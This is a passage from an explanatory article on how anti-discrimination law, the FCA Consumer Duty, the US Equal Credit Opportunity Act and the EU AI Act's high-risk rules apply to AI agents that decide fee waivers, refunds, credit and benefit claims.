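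A company might defend its agent as a way to prevent fraud, which is a legitimate aim. But the company would have more trouble showing that the practice was proportionate if fixed questions would have caught as much fraud with less harm to the group.

The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, which has applied to financial firms since July 2023, covers some people whom the Equality Act does not. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including those whose health, recent life events, limited finances or limited skills make them especially vulnerable to harm. Someone who has just lost her job or reads poorly could count as vulnerable. Firms must monitor whether vulnerable customers get worse outcomes than others and act if they do. Firms do not have to grant every request, but a bank that never compares how its agent treats vulnerable customers and others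 would struggle to show that it complies.

### Credit in the US and high-risk AI in the EU

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by characteristics such as race, sex, national origin and age. It covers existing accounts as well as applications, so it probably applies to decisions to waive credit card fees. For decades, federal regulators accepted that a lender could break this law through disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination.

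The federal government has since turned against that view. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and in November the CFPB proposed a rule stating that the Act does not cover disparate impact. Regardless of that rule's status, a federal regulator is now unlikely to pursue a lender over an unintended style effect. A lender that deliberately used dialect as a proxy for race would still break the law. States also enforce their own rules. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that included disparate impact from its automated lending model.

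The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on uses that it lists as high-risk. These uses include deciding on behalf of a public authority who can receive or keep essential benefits, and assessing a person's creditworthiness. An agent that decides claims for emergency welfare payments would normally fall under these duties. An agent that only waives late fees for a bank probably would not, but it might if it also assessed whether customers qualified for more credit. Deciding whether to grant a late refund request at an online shop is not on the list.

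The list also includes emotion recognition, but the Act defines it as inferring emotions from biometric data. Software can therefore be high-risk for detecting distress in a caller's voice, but not for detecting it in her typed message.

High-risk systems need risk management, activity logs, human oversight and checks of their data for bias. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but according to The National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, so the December 2027 date applies to decisions about benefits and credit.
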